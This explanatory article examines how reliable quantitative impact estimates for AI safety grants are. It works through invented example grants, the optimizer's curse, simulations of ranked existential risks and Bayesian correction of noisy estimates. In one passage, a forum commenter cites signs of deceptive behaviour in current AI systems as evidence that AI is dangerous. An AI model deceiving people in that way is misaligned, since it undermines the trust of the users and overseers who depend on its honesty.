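# How Reliable Are Quantitative Impact Estimates for AI Safety Work?

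## How an impact estimate for AI safety work is built

An impact estimate is a number for how much a piece of work changes an outcome. In AI safety, the field of research, policy and training that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing great harm, the outcome is usually the probability of a catastrophe. The work, or *intervention*, may be a grant, a research project or a fellowship programme. A typical estimate is of how much a $1 million donation to an organisation would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. The reduction is often given in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

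### Who uses such estimates

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety work in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. A grantmaker can have 500 projects to choose from after a single request for proposals.

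Few grantmakers run a full calculation for each grant. 80,000 Hours describes them using rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar past grants, with rough arithmetic for smaller questions such as how many people will attend a conference. Longview, which advises large donors, lists cost-effectiveness on its *Grantmaking* page among the questions its staff ask early about every grant. In *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*, Founders Pledge justified five grants worth over $1 million by the gaps they fill in the testing and governance of AI systems, but gave no figure for the risk they remove. Still, a funder who picks one proposal over another acts as if the chosen one would do more good per dollar, even if nobody writes down an estimate.

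People choosing careers face the same calculation, with a working life in place of the grant. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, used an estimate to compare safety research with founding companies and donating the profits. Other estimates compare AI safety with global health, where GiveWell, a charity evaluator, can draw on field trials. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities released a model that compares global health, animal welfare and the prevention of human extinction in one unit, equivalent to years of healthy human life per $1,000.

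No equivalent of GiveWell exists for AI safety. Trazzi (2025) asked for one in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*. Michael Dickens, who writes about his own giving in detail, replied that nobody could match GiveWell's rigour in this field. He thought rough estimates were possible, but that readers would dispute the made-up inputs and that changing the inputs would change the results radically. He still wanted more of them. Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Coefficient and once worked at GiveWell, added that such estimates go out of date, because a line of research can fall out of fashion within a few years and an organisation that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election.

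### An invented grant

Suppose a donor considers giving $1 million to a small research group. The table uses only invented numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Factor | Invented value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an AI catastrophe if nobody did safety work | 10% | 1,000 basis points |
| Share of that risk the whole field can remove | 10% | 100 basis points |
| The grant's share of the field's work ($1 million out of $10 billion) | 0.01% | 0.01 basis points |
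| Chance that the work would not have happened anyway | 50% | 0.005 basis points |

The grant lowers the risk by 0.005 basis points, or five billionths of a basis point per dollar. That works out to $200 million per basis point.

Only the $1 million is a matter of record. The first factor is a forecast of an unprecedented event. The second is a *tractability parameter*, the assumed fall in risk for a given amount of safety work, and Hazem concedes that nobody has measured it. Estimators often state it per doubling of effort instead. If each doubling of the field's work removed 5% of the remaining risk, adding $1 million to $10 billion would be about one seven-thousandth of a doubling, and the estimate for the same grant would be about 0.003 basis points. The two methods give fairly similar results here only by coincidence, since the numbers are invented.

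The third factor assumes that each dollar of the grant achieves as much as the average dollar. Donors want to know what the next dollar would achieve, which may be much less if the best projects are already funded, or much more if this group is unusually good.

The last factor makes this an estimate of *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. If another funder would have paid for the same work at the same time, the donor can't count the group's research as impact, however good it is. The other funder's million is then free for something else, though, and a careful estimate would include the value of that. Delay matters too. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers leaving a major AI company who both had other offers. She thinks the grant would probably not have happened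 if Coefficient had moved more slowly. But a proposal may still lack money because other funders saw a flaw in it.

The counterfactual impacts of several contributors may not add up to their combined impact. If two donors fund a project that would fail without both grants, each can correctly claim the whole effect, so their claims add up to twice the actual effect. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, would give each donor half.

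### What kind of number comes out

The 0.005 basis points is an *expected value*, which is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. On the simplest reading, the grant has a one in two million chance of preventing catastrophe and otherwise changes nothing. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the expected value is 4,000 lives saved, at $250 each. GiveWell's top charities save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500, by the figures Hazem cites. The grant can therefore look more cost-effective than bed nets on paper, even though it almost certainly won't save anyone by preventing a catastrophe.

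So far each factor has been a *point estimate*, a single best guess. A *distribution* instead gives the plausible values and how likely each is. In this example, the evaluator might take 0.005 as the middle value and see a 90% chance that the right figure lies between 0.0005 and 0.05. A common choice is the *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. An estimate is then as likely to be too high by some factor, such as ten, as too low by the same factor. This distribution suits quantities that come from multiplying positive factors.

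It also makes the mean higher than the median. The *median* is the value with half the probability on either side, here 0.005. The *mean* is the average, here about 0.013, more than two and a half times the median. The mean is higher because a value at the top of the range lies 0.045 above the median, while one at the bottom lies only 0.0045 below it. About three-quarters of the probability lies below the mean. Two people with the same belief may therefore quote different figures: the median if they want the likeliest side of a bet, or the mean if they want to maximise expected value.

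Worse, the choice of unit changes the average. Dividing $1 million by the mean effect gives about $75 million per basis point. Averaging the price over the same distribution gives about $530 million, because the price is enormous in cases where the grant does almost nothing. For a fixed budget, the first method is right because the donor wants to add up the risk removed. The gap can be far wider in practice. For technical safety research, a single model in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) gave a median price of about $27 million per basis point and a mean of about $94 billion.

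An evaluator also starts with a *prior*, the distribution of values that seemed plausible before seeing a particular estimate. If experience suggested that $1 million grants of this sort remove about 0.001 basis points, an estimate of 0.005 suggests a better grant than usual but warrants some caution. An evaluator who trusted the prior and the new estimate equally, and compared values by ratio, would take their geometric mean, about 0.0022 basis points.

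### Noise, bias, wrong structure, wrong sign

If the right answer for the invented grant is 0.005 and ten evaluators estimate it separately, one might arrive at 0.002 and another at 0.012. Errors like these, which fall on both sides with no pattern, are called *noise*. Averaging many independent estimates reduces noise, and reporting a wide enough range warns readers about it. Noise causes problems when a donor compares many grants and picks the one with the highest estimate, because that grant probably ranks first partly by luck.

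*Bias* pushes every estimate in the same direction. Suppose all ten evaluators accept the applicants' claim that there is a 50% chance the work would not happen otherwise, when the true chance is 10%. Each result is then five times too high, and adding a hundred evaluators who use the same source would not correct the error. 80,000 Hours warns that applicants may skew what they report, and advises grantmakers to seek out former colleagues and neutral experts.

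An estimate has a *wrong structure* when its formula leaves out a factor or combines the factors incorrectly. The invented estimate has no term for whether AI companies adopt the research. If they adopt one result in five, the answer falls to 0.001. Neither more careful estimates of the four existing factors nor the published range would have revealed this omission. Rethink Priorities acknowledge of their own model that a range built from uncertain inputs is too narrow if the choice of inputs is also in doubt.

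The invented formula also cannot represent harm, because multiplying four positive numbers never gives a negative one. Commenters on Hazem raised this problem. Dickens argued that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, went further and argued that the whole difficulty is having a positive effect, and that even worthless work does harm by drawing attention away. Neither gave a measurement, but grantmakers do report grants they regret, and 80,000 Hours mentions advocacy that provoked a political backlash and poor research that discredited a promising approach.

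The possibility of harm can greatly reduce a grant's expected value or make it negative. If the invented grant has a 70% chance of removing 0.005 basis points of risk and a 30% chance of adding as much, its expected value drops to 0.002 basis points. If the potential harm is three times as large as the potential benefit, the expected value is below zero.

### Why nobody can check the answer against the outcome

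A drug trial compares patients who get the drug with patients who get a placebo. There is only one world to observe, either with the grant or without it, so NunoSempere classes randomised trials of reduced extinction risk as impossible.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens does little to test the estimate. In the invented case, the field's work lowers the risk from 10% to about 9%. The probability that the century ends without a catastrophe is 91% without the grant and 91.00005% with it, so either outcome would be practically no evidence about the grant's effect. Even an experimenter who could run copies of the world would need about five trillion in each arm of the trial for the usual 80% chance of detecting so small a difference.

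Evaluators can observe only a *proxy outcome*, a measurable result that stands in for reduced risk. NunoSempere suggests comparing applicants who just made it into a fellowship with those who just missed, or randomising admission over several years. Few AI safety programmes are large enough for this, and few organisations have tried it.

Forecasts of proxies are easier to produce. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, by a staff member at FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting, describes how the company's system assessed 18 funding proposals in the summer of 2026. For each proposal, the system forecast the chance that an outside body would act on the work by the end of 2028, with and without the donation. Both forecasts matter because donors tend to fund projects that would have succeeded anyway, so a donation is also evidence that a project will succeed. For ControlAI, a campaign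 group, the chance of listing 250 members of parliament as supporters rose from 39% with no donation to 70% with $1 million. For the Tarbell Center, which funds journalism about AI, the chance that official proceedings would cite its work twice rose only from 78% to 81%.

These forecasts come from automated web research, and only one in each pair can ever be tested, because the donor will either give or not. There is also no known rate for converting signatures on a campaign statement into basis points of risk reduction, so someone still has to judge how much the signatures of 250 parliamentarians lower the risk.

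### A reliable number, ranking or decision

Impact estimates can be far too high or too low and still rank two grants correctly. Suppose a second invented grant matches the first, except that its work has an 80% chance of not happening without the grant. Its estimated impact is 0.008 basis points, against 0.005 for the first. If the true probability of catastrophe is 1% instead of 10%, both figures fall tenfold and the second grant is still 1.6 times as good. Any factor the two grants share cancels out, so people who disagree sharply about how likely catastrophe is may not need to settle that to choose between them. The disagreement does matter if the grants guard against different dangers, or if one helps only when advanced AI arrives late.

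The part of the estimate specific to each group does not cancel, and it can be hard to judge. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* sorted safety organisations by how their work is supposed to help, but after about 20 hours of work it ended without a clear way to rank the six that were seeking donations.

Decisions tolerate error differently because they depend on whether an estimate clears a threshold. When AI safety work is compared with global health, the shared factors no longer cancel, but there is still some room for error. With a 1% probability of catastrophe, the hypothetical grant costs $2,500 per expected life saved, which is still below GiveWell's range, but at 0.1% it costs $25,000 and is clearly the worse option. Within AI safety, the comparison is with other uses of the same money. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, notes that Coefficient passes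 over some spending it believes would do good because the return falls below its bar. A funder can therefore reject a grant even when the estimate ranks it correctly and is right that its effect is positive.

NunoSempere tries to set such thresholds in dollars per basis point, in work published in July 2026 but written some years earlier. A funder should pay eagerly below about $5.4 million per basis point, roughly the price at which the $3 billion to $15 billion then available for reducing extinction risk would eliminate the whole risk. A funder should refuse above about $3 billion per basis point, because at that price even mobilising all of humanity could not solve the problem. The invented grant, at $200 million per basis point, would have to be 37 times more cost-effective to reach the first threshold and 15 times less cost-effective to reach the second.

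## Why the option that looks best is usually overestimated

A funder who estimates the impact of several grants and picks the one with the highest figure should expect it to achieve less than that. This holds even when each estimate is *unbiased*, meaning its errors would average zero over many repetitions. The top grant usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate happened to be too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper in *Management Science*. Economists already knew a version of it from auctions, where the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has often underestimated its costs.

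### The highest of several noisy estimates

The theorem has a short proof, which Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Call the grant with the highest estimate A, and the grant that is truly best B. They may be the same grant. With V for an estimate and μ for a true value:

V(A) − μ(A) ≥ V(A) − μ(B) ≥ V(B) − μ(B)

The first step holds because B is truly at least as good as A, and the second because A has the higher estimate. The right-hand side is the error in B's estimate. B is the best grant whatever the estimates turn out to be, so its error averages zero. The winner's error therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever noise has some chance of putting the wrong grant on top.

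The excess depends on how many options the funder compares. The table assumes that the options are all equally good and that the errors follow a bell curve. The middle column gives the average excess in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the errors spread. The last column applies it to the invented $1 million grant, where the evaluator gave a 90% chance that the right figure was within a factor of ten of the estimate.

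| Equally good grants compared | Average excess of the top estimate | Typical overestimate for grants like the invented one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 2.2 times |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.3 times |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8.6 times |
| 100 | 2.51 | 33 times |
| 500 | 3.04 | 70 times |

Overestimation is worst when grants are equally good, because the ranking then reflects only noise. When grants differ in value, a funder can usually pick the best one and still overestimate it. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values lie a fixed distance apart. A programming error made the overestimates look too small in the published results, and Smith and Winkler (2007) gave new figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*. With one standard deviation between neighbours, the best option ranks first 73% of the time, and the top-ranked option is overestimated by an average of 0.54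 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first reported. With two standard deviations between neighbours, the best option ranks first 92% of the time, and the average overestimate is still 0.21.

The excess adds up over many grants instead of averaging out. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, recalls a 2007 paper he wrote with two colleagues about a series of separate choices, each between two options. If a funder always takes the better-looking option, the sum of the chosen estimates is too high, because selection tends to push each chosen estimate upward. Over fifty choices between equally good pairs, the excess comes to about 28 standard deviations of a single estimate. Without selection, random errors would typically put the total of fifty estimates off by about seven standard deviations, in either direction. Dividing the money among the top few grants on one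 list reduces the excess only a little. If ten grants are equally good, the top three estimates are still too high by 1.07 standard deviations on average.

The proof doesn't depend on using a spreadsheet, so grantmakers who rank proposals by gut feeling face the same problem. The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Tuck School of Business professor Daniel Feiler* (2017) describes a paper in which Feiler and two co-authors concluded that people who are less sure what their options are worth are more prone to expect too much from the one they pick.

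### When some estimates are noisier than others

If all the estimates are equally noisy, the top one is usually too high, but that option is still the best bet. Unequal noise is more damaging because it can put a worse option on top. An option with a wide range of error is more likely to get a very high or very low estimate, and a funder who looks only at the top of the list sees only the high ones.

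The pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated both situations in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026). In the first, an evaluator compared 30 charitable interventions. Their true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the errors in the evaluator's estimates had a standard deviation of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the median overestimate of the top-ranked intervention was about 50 lives, or around 25% of its actual value. The evaluator picked the truly best intervention slightly more than half the time, and most of the wrong picks were still among the true top three.

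These figures agree with a calculation by hand. The estimates have a standard deviation of about 112, and the highest of 30 draws lies about two standard deviations above the average, so the top estimate should be near 228 lives. A fifth of the variance in the estimates is noise, so a fifth of the top estimate is also noise. That leaves a real effect of about 183 lives, which the top estimate exceeds by 25%.

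In the second version, titotal made half the interventions "speculative", with errors four times as large but true effects drawn from the same distribution. A speculative intervention topped the list 93% of the time, and in most runs it was the wrong choice. A funder who picked the best-looking grounded intervention saved nearly twice as many lives as one who picked the top of the list. By the same arithmetic, the best-looking speculative intervention has an estimate of about 390 lives but saves about 78, while the best-looking grounded one has an estimate of about 194 and saves about 155.

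This result depends on the assumption that speculative interventions vary no more in their true effects than grounded ones, and titotal warns that other values would give other results. A modest change would reverse the advice. If the true effects of the speculative half had a standard deviation of about 150 instead of 100, the two strategies would do equally well, and above that the speculative pick would do better. People who fund AI safety often believe that its best projects are many times better than its average ones. If they are right, noisy estimates alone are a poor reason to leave the field. But they would need evidence for that belief besides the estimates, since noise also makes the best-looking projects appear far above average.

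Denrell and Liu (2012) showed in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that when luck plays a large part in performance, the most successful people may not even be the ones with the highest expected ability. A funder faces a similar problem when nobody can tell which estimates are the noisy ones. Suppose true effects again have a standard deviation of 100 lives, and half the estimates have errors of 50 and the other half errors of 500. The average number of lives saved then falls from about 84 for interventions with an estimate of 200 to about 18 for those with an estimate of 400, because an estimate that high almost certainly comes from the unreliable half.

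### Errors that several estimates share

Estimates of AI safety grants share inputs, such as the probability of catastrophe, so their errors are not independent. Smith and Winkler expected such dependence to weaken the optimizer's curse. In their example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the funder picks an overestimated option. If the estimates are always both too high or both too low, that chance falls to 50%, and the chosen estimate is right on average.

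When the estimates share some of their error, the best-looking grant is overestimated by less. If ten grants are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the highest estimate is too high by 0.77 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.54 if the errors were independent.

Errors shared across AI safety estimates don't cancel when AI safety is compared with global health, though, so the whole field acts like one option with a single large error. A donor who chooses a cause and then a grant within it is therefore much more exposed to the curse when choosing the cause.

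The overestimation is also worse when errors run in opposite directions. For example, one grant might be useful only if advanced AI arrives soon, and another only if it arrives late. An evaluator who is wrong about the date will overrate one grant and underrate the other, and will tend to choose the overrated one.

### A ranking of threats to humanity

The curse grows with the size of the errors, and estimates of the chance that some threat will wipe out humanity probably have some of the largest errors. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, June 2026) models a ranking of such threats. If the 10% probability of catastrophe used for the invented grant were 50,000 times too high, the cost per expected life saved would be $12.5 million instead of $250.

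An imaginary evaluator in the model considers 100 threats. Each threat's true probability of causing extinction is drawn from a *power law*, a distribution in which small values are common and large ones become rarer at a steady rate. With titotal's settings (an exponent of 2 and a minimum of one in ten million), one threat in ten has a probability above one in a million, and one in a hundred has a probability above one in 100,000. The evaluator's estimate multiplies the true probability by a random error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. The model caps estimates at 100%.

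Over several thousand runs, the top-ranked threat typically looked like a 1% risk when its true probability was about one in a million. The median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000.

titotal then varied the inputs one at a time. With 10 threats on the list, the median overestimate was around 1,000 times, and with 1,000 threats it was around a million. Each extra order of magnitude in the standard deviation of the errors multiplied the overestimate by about 100. A steeper power law made little difference, and a flatter one reduced the overestimate noticeably. Even an evaluator who underestimated every threat by an average factor of 1,000 still overestimated the top one by about a factor of ten. Only a combination of favourable settings removed the effect: a short list, smaller errors, a much flatter distribution of threats and a strong optimistic bias.

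Most of the headline number follows from the number of threats (100) and the standard deviation of the errors (two orders of magnitude). The largest of 100 random errors is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which here is five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. The real differences between threats have little effect, because under the power law 90% of threats are within a factor of 20 of one another, while the middle 90% of the errors span a factor of nearly four million.

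The power law does matter a great deal for what the result implies about AI. Under the default settings, a random threat has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a true probability above 1%, so even a list of 100 will almost never contain one. If an evaluator examined a single threat, with no list to create the curse, and estimated its probability at 10%, the chance that the true probability exceeds 1% would still be only about 1 in 2,700 by Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine an estimate with a prior. Accepting these settings therefore means assuming, before any ranking, that serious threats are nearly non-existent. Because no probability exceeds 100%, a threat with a true probability of 10% can't be overestimated more than tenfold, and an overestimate of 50,000 times is possible only if the true probability is below 0.002%.

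In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post, dan.pandori similarly objected that the true risks were too close together and the errors too large, and that those two choices produced the result. titotal replied with milder settings (an exponent of 1.5 and errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude) and still found a median overestimate of more than 100 times. With that exponent, the chance that a random threat exceeds 1% rises to about 1 in 300, so a list of 100 would include at least one such threat about a quarter of the time.

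Two moderate changes therefore cut the overestimate by a factor of several hundred, and no data can show which settings are right. Even an overestimate of 100 times would raise the invented grant's cost to $25,000 per expected life saved, several times the cost at GiveWell's top charities. dan.pandori later conceded that his case for smaller errors was weak.

titotal names the power law as the likeliest place for the argument to fail. He chose it because the sizes of earthquakes, wars and asteroid impacts roughly follow such laws, but those compare large and small events of one kind, whereas the model compares different kinds of threat. Human extinction has never happened, so there are no frequencies to fit. He also left out shared errors, which would probably shrink the effect, and he thinks the true overestimate could be orders of magnitude higher or lower than his median. He still concludes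 that published risk estimates are more likely than not far too high. The model supports that much only for readers who already think large risks are very rare.

### Whether anyone picked AI from a list

The curse applies only when an option is selected because it was estimated to be high. titotal accepts that it wouldn't apply to somebody who picked one threat at random and estimated only that. He argues that AI wasn't picked at random, because people get asked about AI rather than supervolcanoes after others have already ranked it as a serious danger, and that those who share the earlier rankers' mistaken beliefs will repeat their errors. titotal recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky rated a war fought with nanotechnology as the top threat in 1999, turned to AI in the early 2000s, and then helped shape the communities that produced later rankings.

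Jack_S, another commenter, called this an extraordinary claim. He argued that several people had independently identified AI as a danger, often long before anyone ranked or quantified such risks. For titotal to be right, he wrote, researchers from quite different backgrounds, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, would have had to absorb a false belief from the people around them without judging the arguments on their merits. He added that newer evidence, including current systems' hacking abilities and signs of deceptive behaviour, has strengthened the case that AI is dangerous.

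Whether ranking or concern came first seems less important than both suggest. A person who reads about a dozen dangers and starts to worry about the one with the most convincing argument has still made a selection, even without writing down a number. Fresh evidence removes the resulting bias. If a second evaluator assesses the winning grant with new sources and without seeing the first figure, the second estimate is free of this bias because its errors played no part in the choice. Likewise, later estimates of AI risk avoid the original selection bias to the extent that they rest on new observations and independent reasoning, but nobody has measured how far they do. They may also have a selection bias of their own, since people who think the risk is high are more likely to join the field and stay in it.

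### When the curse changes the decision

When grants have similar prospects and equally noisy estimates, correcting for the curse lowers all the estimates without changing their order. Gelman stresses that the optimizer expects too much from its decisions, but the decisions themselves aren't bad. MaxReith, in a comment on *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, made the same point about titotal's main model, where the top-ranked threat is probably not the worst one and its estimate is far too high, but choosing it is still the best bet. Another commenter, David T, thought the curse was a clear reason to spread money across causes, but simon replied that in the simplest version of the model, putting everything on the top option still gives the highest expected value. Spreading the money needs a further reason, such as falling returns as a cause receives more of it.

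An inflated figure can still lead to a wrong decision when the donor compares it with something outside the list. At $250 per expected life saved, the invented grant looks at least 12 times cheaper than GiveWell's top charities. If it was the best-looking of ten equally good grants, correcting for the typical 8.6-fold overestimate raises the cost to about $2,150, which is still slightly better than bed nets. If it was the best-looking of 500 such grants, the corrected cost is about $17,500, and the donor should have bought bed nets instead. Two donors with the same estimate for the same grant may therefore need to decide differently, depending on how many other grants each considered.

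The ranking can be wrong when some estimates are less reliable than others, as they are between causes. titotal also ran the threat model with half the threats "grounded" and half speculative, giving the grounded estimates errors of one order of magnitude and the speculative ones errors of two. The top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one in the median case, but the grounded threat was really about four times as dangerous as the speculative one. He noted that Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, put the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war. titotal argued that if Ord also thought his AI figure was much less certain, he could reasonably conclude that nuclear war was the greater threat.

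That reversal again requires the two groups to have the same distribution of true values, an assumption Jim Buhler questioned in July 2026. Someone who has studied many global health programmes knows that few are extraordinarily effective, and so has good reason to doubt a spectacular estimate for a poorly tested one. Buhler saw no comparable body of experience covering both global health and extinction prevention, and he would expect an intervention against extinction to be far better or far worse than the health programmes.

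## Correcting estimates with a Bayesian prior

How much to trust an unusually high impact estimate depends on what seemed plausible beforehand. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticized donors who multiply several rough guesses, admit that the result is unreliable, and act on it anyway because the errors seem as likely to go one way as the other. By that reasoning, a donor would let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit if a wild guess suggested that $1,000 of medical research could save two lives.

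Karnofsky gives the example of a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars, which most people would rank below one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones to every beer's record, each with the site's average score of 3.66. The same rule would give the two restaurants 3.97 and 4.70. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, and their number is a judgment call. Karnofsky believed that BeerAdvocate had once used more, and that cutting the number changed its rankings dramatically, moving little-known beers above mainstream ones.

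### How much weight an estimate deserves

Suppose the true effects of grants follow a bell curve with average m and variance T, where the *variance* is the square of the standard deviation. An estimate x equals a grant's true effect plus an error with variance E. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible effect θ by the probability of getting the estimate x if θ were the truth. The product of two bell curves is another bell curve. At its peak, a small step towards x gains as much on one curve as it loses on the other:

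(θ − m) / T = (x − θ) / E

Solving for θ gives the corrected estimate:

θ = m + w(x − m), where w = 1 / (1 + E/T)

The evaluator should move from the prior average toward the estimate by a fraction of the distance between them, and the weight w is that fraction. Smith and Winkler proposed this method to correct for the optimizer's curse. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked through the mathematics for Karnofsky.

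titotal applied the formula to his simulated charities, using a prior average of zero and the true spread of 100 lives. For grounded interventions, with errors of 50, the weight is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. For speculative ones, with errors of 200, the weight is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the same estimate becomes 50. The evaluator also learns much less in the second case. The standard deviation of the plausible values falls from 100 to 45 after a grounded estimate, but only to 89 after a speculative one.

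The weight an estimate should get relative to the prior depends only on the ratio between the spread of true effects and the spread of estimation errors. If both spreads were four times as large for speculative interventions as for grounded ones, both kinds of estimate should get the same weight.

With these weights, the estimate for titotal's top-ranked intervention was as likely to be too low as too high. Corrected estimates also led to the right choice between the best-looking grounded and speculative interventions 75% of the time, up from about 30% with raw estimates. But titotal knew exactly which weights to use because he had set the spreads himself.

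Further evidence raises the weight. The average of four independent estimates, each with an error of 200, has an error of 100 and gets a weight of 0.5. The average of sixteen such estimates gets 0.8. Karnofsky likewise put more trust in conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. If the estimates share assumptions, the weight rises less.

Karnofsky also applied the formula to *Pascal's mugging*, a puzzle in which a stranger asks for a little money and promises an enormous benefit in return. However unlikely it is that the stranger is honest, a large enough promise can make paying look worthwhile. Karnofsky used a bell-curve prior with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assumed that a claim of size X has an error of size X. The corrected value is then X/(X² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000.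 Under these assumptions, a donor who simply allowed a 99.99% chance that a claim was worthless would discount large claims far too little, because a claim of one million would still be valued at 100.

### A grant that looks a thousand times better

Because impact estimates multiply several factors, an evaluator would usually apply the formula to logarithms. Suppose a grant looks 1,000 times as cost-effective as a benchmark, and the estimate's error has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The prior is centred on the benchmark, so a typical grant is as cost-effective as the benchmark.

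| Standard deviation of the prior | Weight on the estimate | Corrected median | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude | 0.06 | 1.5 times the benchmark | 2.8 times the benchmark |
| One order | 0.2 | 4 | 33 |
| Two orders | 0.5 | 32 | 6,300 |
| Three orders | 0.69 | 120 | 180,000 |

In the second row, the estimate is three orders of magnitude above the benchmark. A weight of 0.2 shrinks that gap to 0.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of four. Widening the prior's standard deviation from one order of magnitude to two multiplies the posterior median by eight and the posterior mean by about 190, though the evidence about the grant is the same.

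The mean lies so far above the median because the correction leaves a lot of uncertainty. For a lognormal distribution, the mean is the median multiplied by 10 to the power of 1.15 times the variance, with the variance measured in squared orders of magnitude. The remaining variance is 0.8 in the second row and 2 in the third, so the mean is about eight times the median in the second row and 200 times the median in the third.

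Half of that mean of 6,300 comes from a chance of about 1 in 1,800 that the grant is more than 1.3 million times as good as the benchmark. If the benchmark is bed nets at $4,000 per life saved, a $1 million grant that good would by itself remove about 40% of the invented 10% risk of AI catastrophe. A sensible donor wouldn't believe in that possibility enough to let it decide a grant. Capping values at 10,000 times the benchmark would cut the mean to about 820.

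The two-order prior has a mean of about 40,000 before anyone makes an estimate. An estimate of 1,000 therefore lowers the expected value, but the corrected mean is still six times the raw estimate. A prior this wide does not protect donors who maximise expected value unless they also limit how good they assume a grant can be.

Russell (2022) argues in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* that errors that balance in orders of magnitude still inflate expected values. Someone who is equally likely to be ten times too low, correct or ten times too high seems unbiased, but the average of 0.1, 1 and 10 is 3.7. A person who knows this should plan to scale high estimates down and, by the same reasoning, surprisingly low ones up. With the one-order prior, a grant that looks a thousandth as good as the benchmark gets a corrected median of a quarter of the benchmark's value. One character in the paper, which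 is written as a dialogue, calls a similar result bizarre. The discount on high estimates is also always finite, so a large enough promised benefit still outweighs it.

The shape of the prior matters as well as its width. If the errors are only half an order of magnitude and the prior is lognormal with a standard deviation of one order, the evaluator divides a claim of 1,000 by four, a claim of one million by 16 and a claim of one billion by 63. A *heavy-tailed* prior gives extreme values more probability than a lognormal does. One such prior is a power law in which the probability of exceeding a value falls about 32-fold with each tenfold increase in that value. Under this prior, the evaluator divides all three claims by about seven. But if the errors are a full order of magnitude, the evaluator divides large claims by about 2,800 under the same power law. A heavy-tailed prior therefore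 avoids large corrections to extreme claims only when the estimates behind them are fairly precise.

### Is the prior too sceptical?

In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, Kaas (2013) responded to Karnofsky and defended efforts to prevent human extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that sought donations for such efforts, funded the paper. Kaas agreed that noisy estimates need adjusting, but argued that Karnofsky's examples assume from the start that very high returns are almost impossible.

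One of those examples has an estimate ten standard deviations above the prior average. A bell curve makes that value about 10²² times less likely than the average. Kaas argued that anyone who gets such an estimate from a fairly precise method should suspect the prior. He quoted Carl Shulman, a researcher on extinction risk, who noted that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Under a bell-curve prior, a charity seven standard deviations above the median has odds of one in hundreds of billions, so such a prior would have ruled out interventions that donors can already fund. A lognormal prior fits this evidence better.

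Karnofsky drew his prior partly from everyday experience of what actions achieve. Kaas doubted that this experience applies to attempts to affect the whole world. He wrote that a donor who had seen a million inefficient animal charities could not conclude that an efficient international aid charity was a one-in-a-million find.

Kaas then tried a simpler model, in which an estimate is either exactly right or the true value is zero. He took a figure from a talk by Anna Salamon, who had estimated that research on AI risk saved about eight lives per dollar in expectation, counting only people already alive. That is roughly $0.10 per life, compared with $1,000 for international aid, so AI research was more cost-effective unless the estimate had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Kaas thought only an extreme prior could make the chance that low.

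His reply is much weaker for less spectacular estimates. The invented grant, at an estimated $250 per expected life saved, would match GiveWell's top charities if the estimate had a 5% to 8% chance of being right. A sceptic could put the chance lower than that without an extreme prior. The model also leaves out the most likely kind of error, in which the grant does some good but far less than estimated.

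Kaas also argued that good evidence can overcome very long odds. A traveller who meets an acquaintance in a foreign country recognises the person at once, even if the odds against meeting were perhaps billions to one. But people recognise faces with very little error. No comparably reliable evidence supports an estimate of how much a grant reduces AI risk, and the weight an estimate gets in Karnofsky's formula depends on how error-prone it is.

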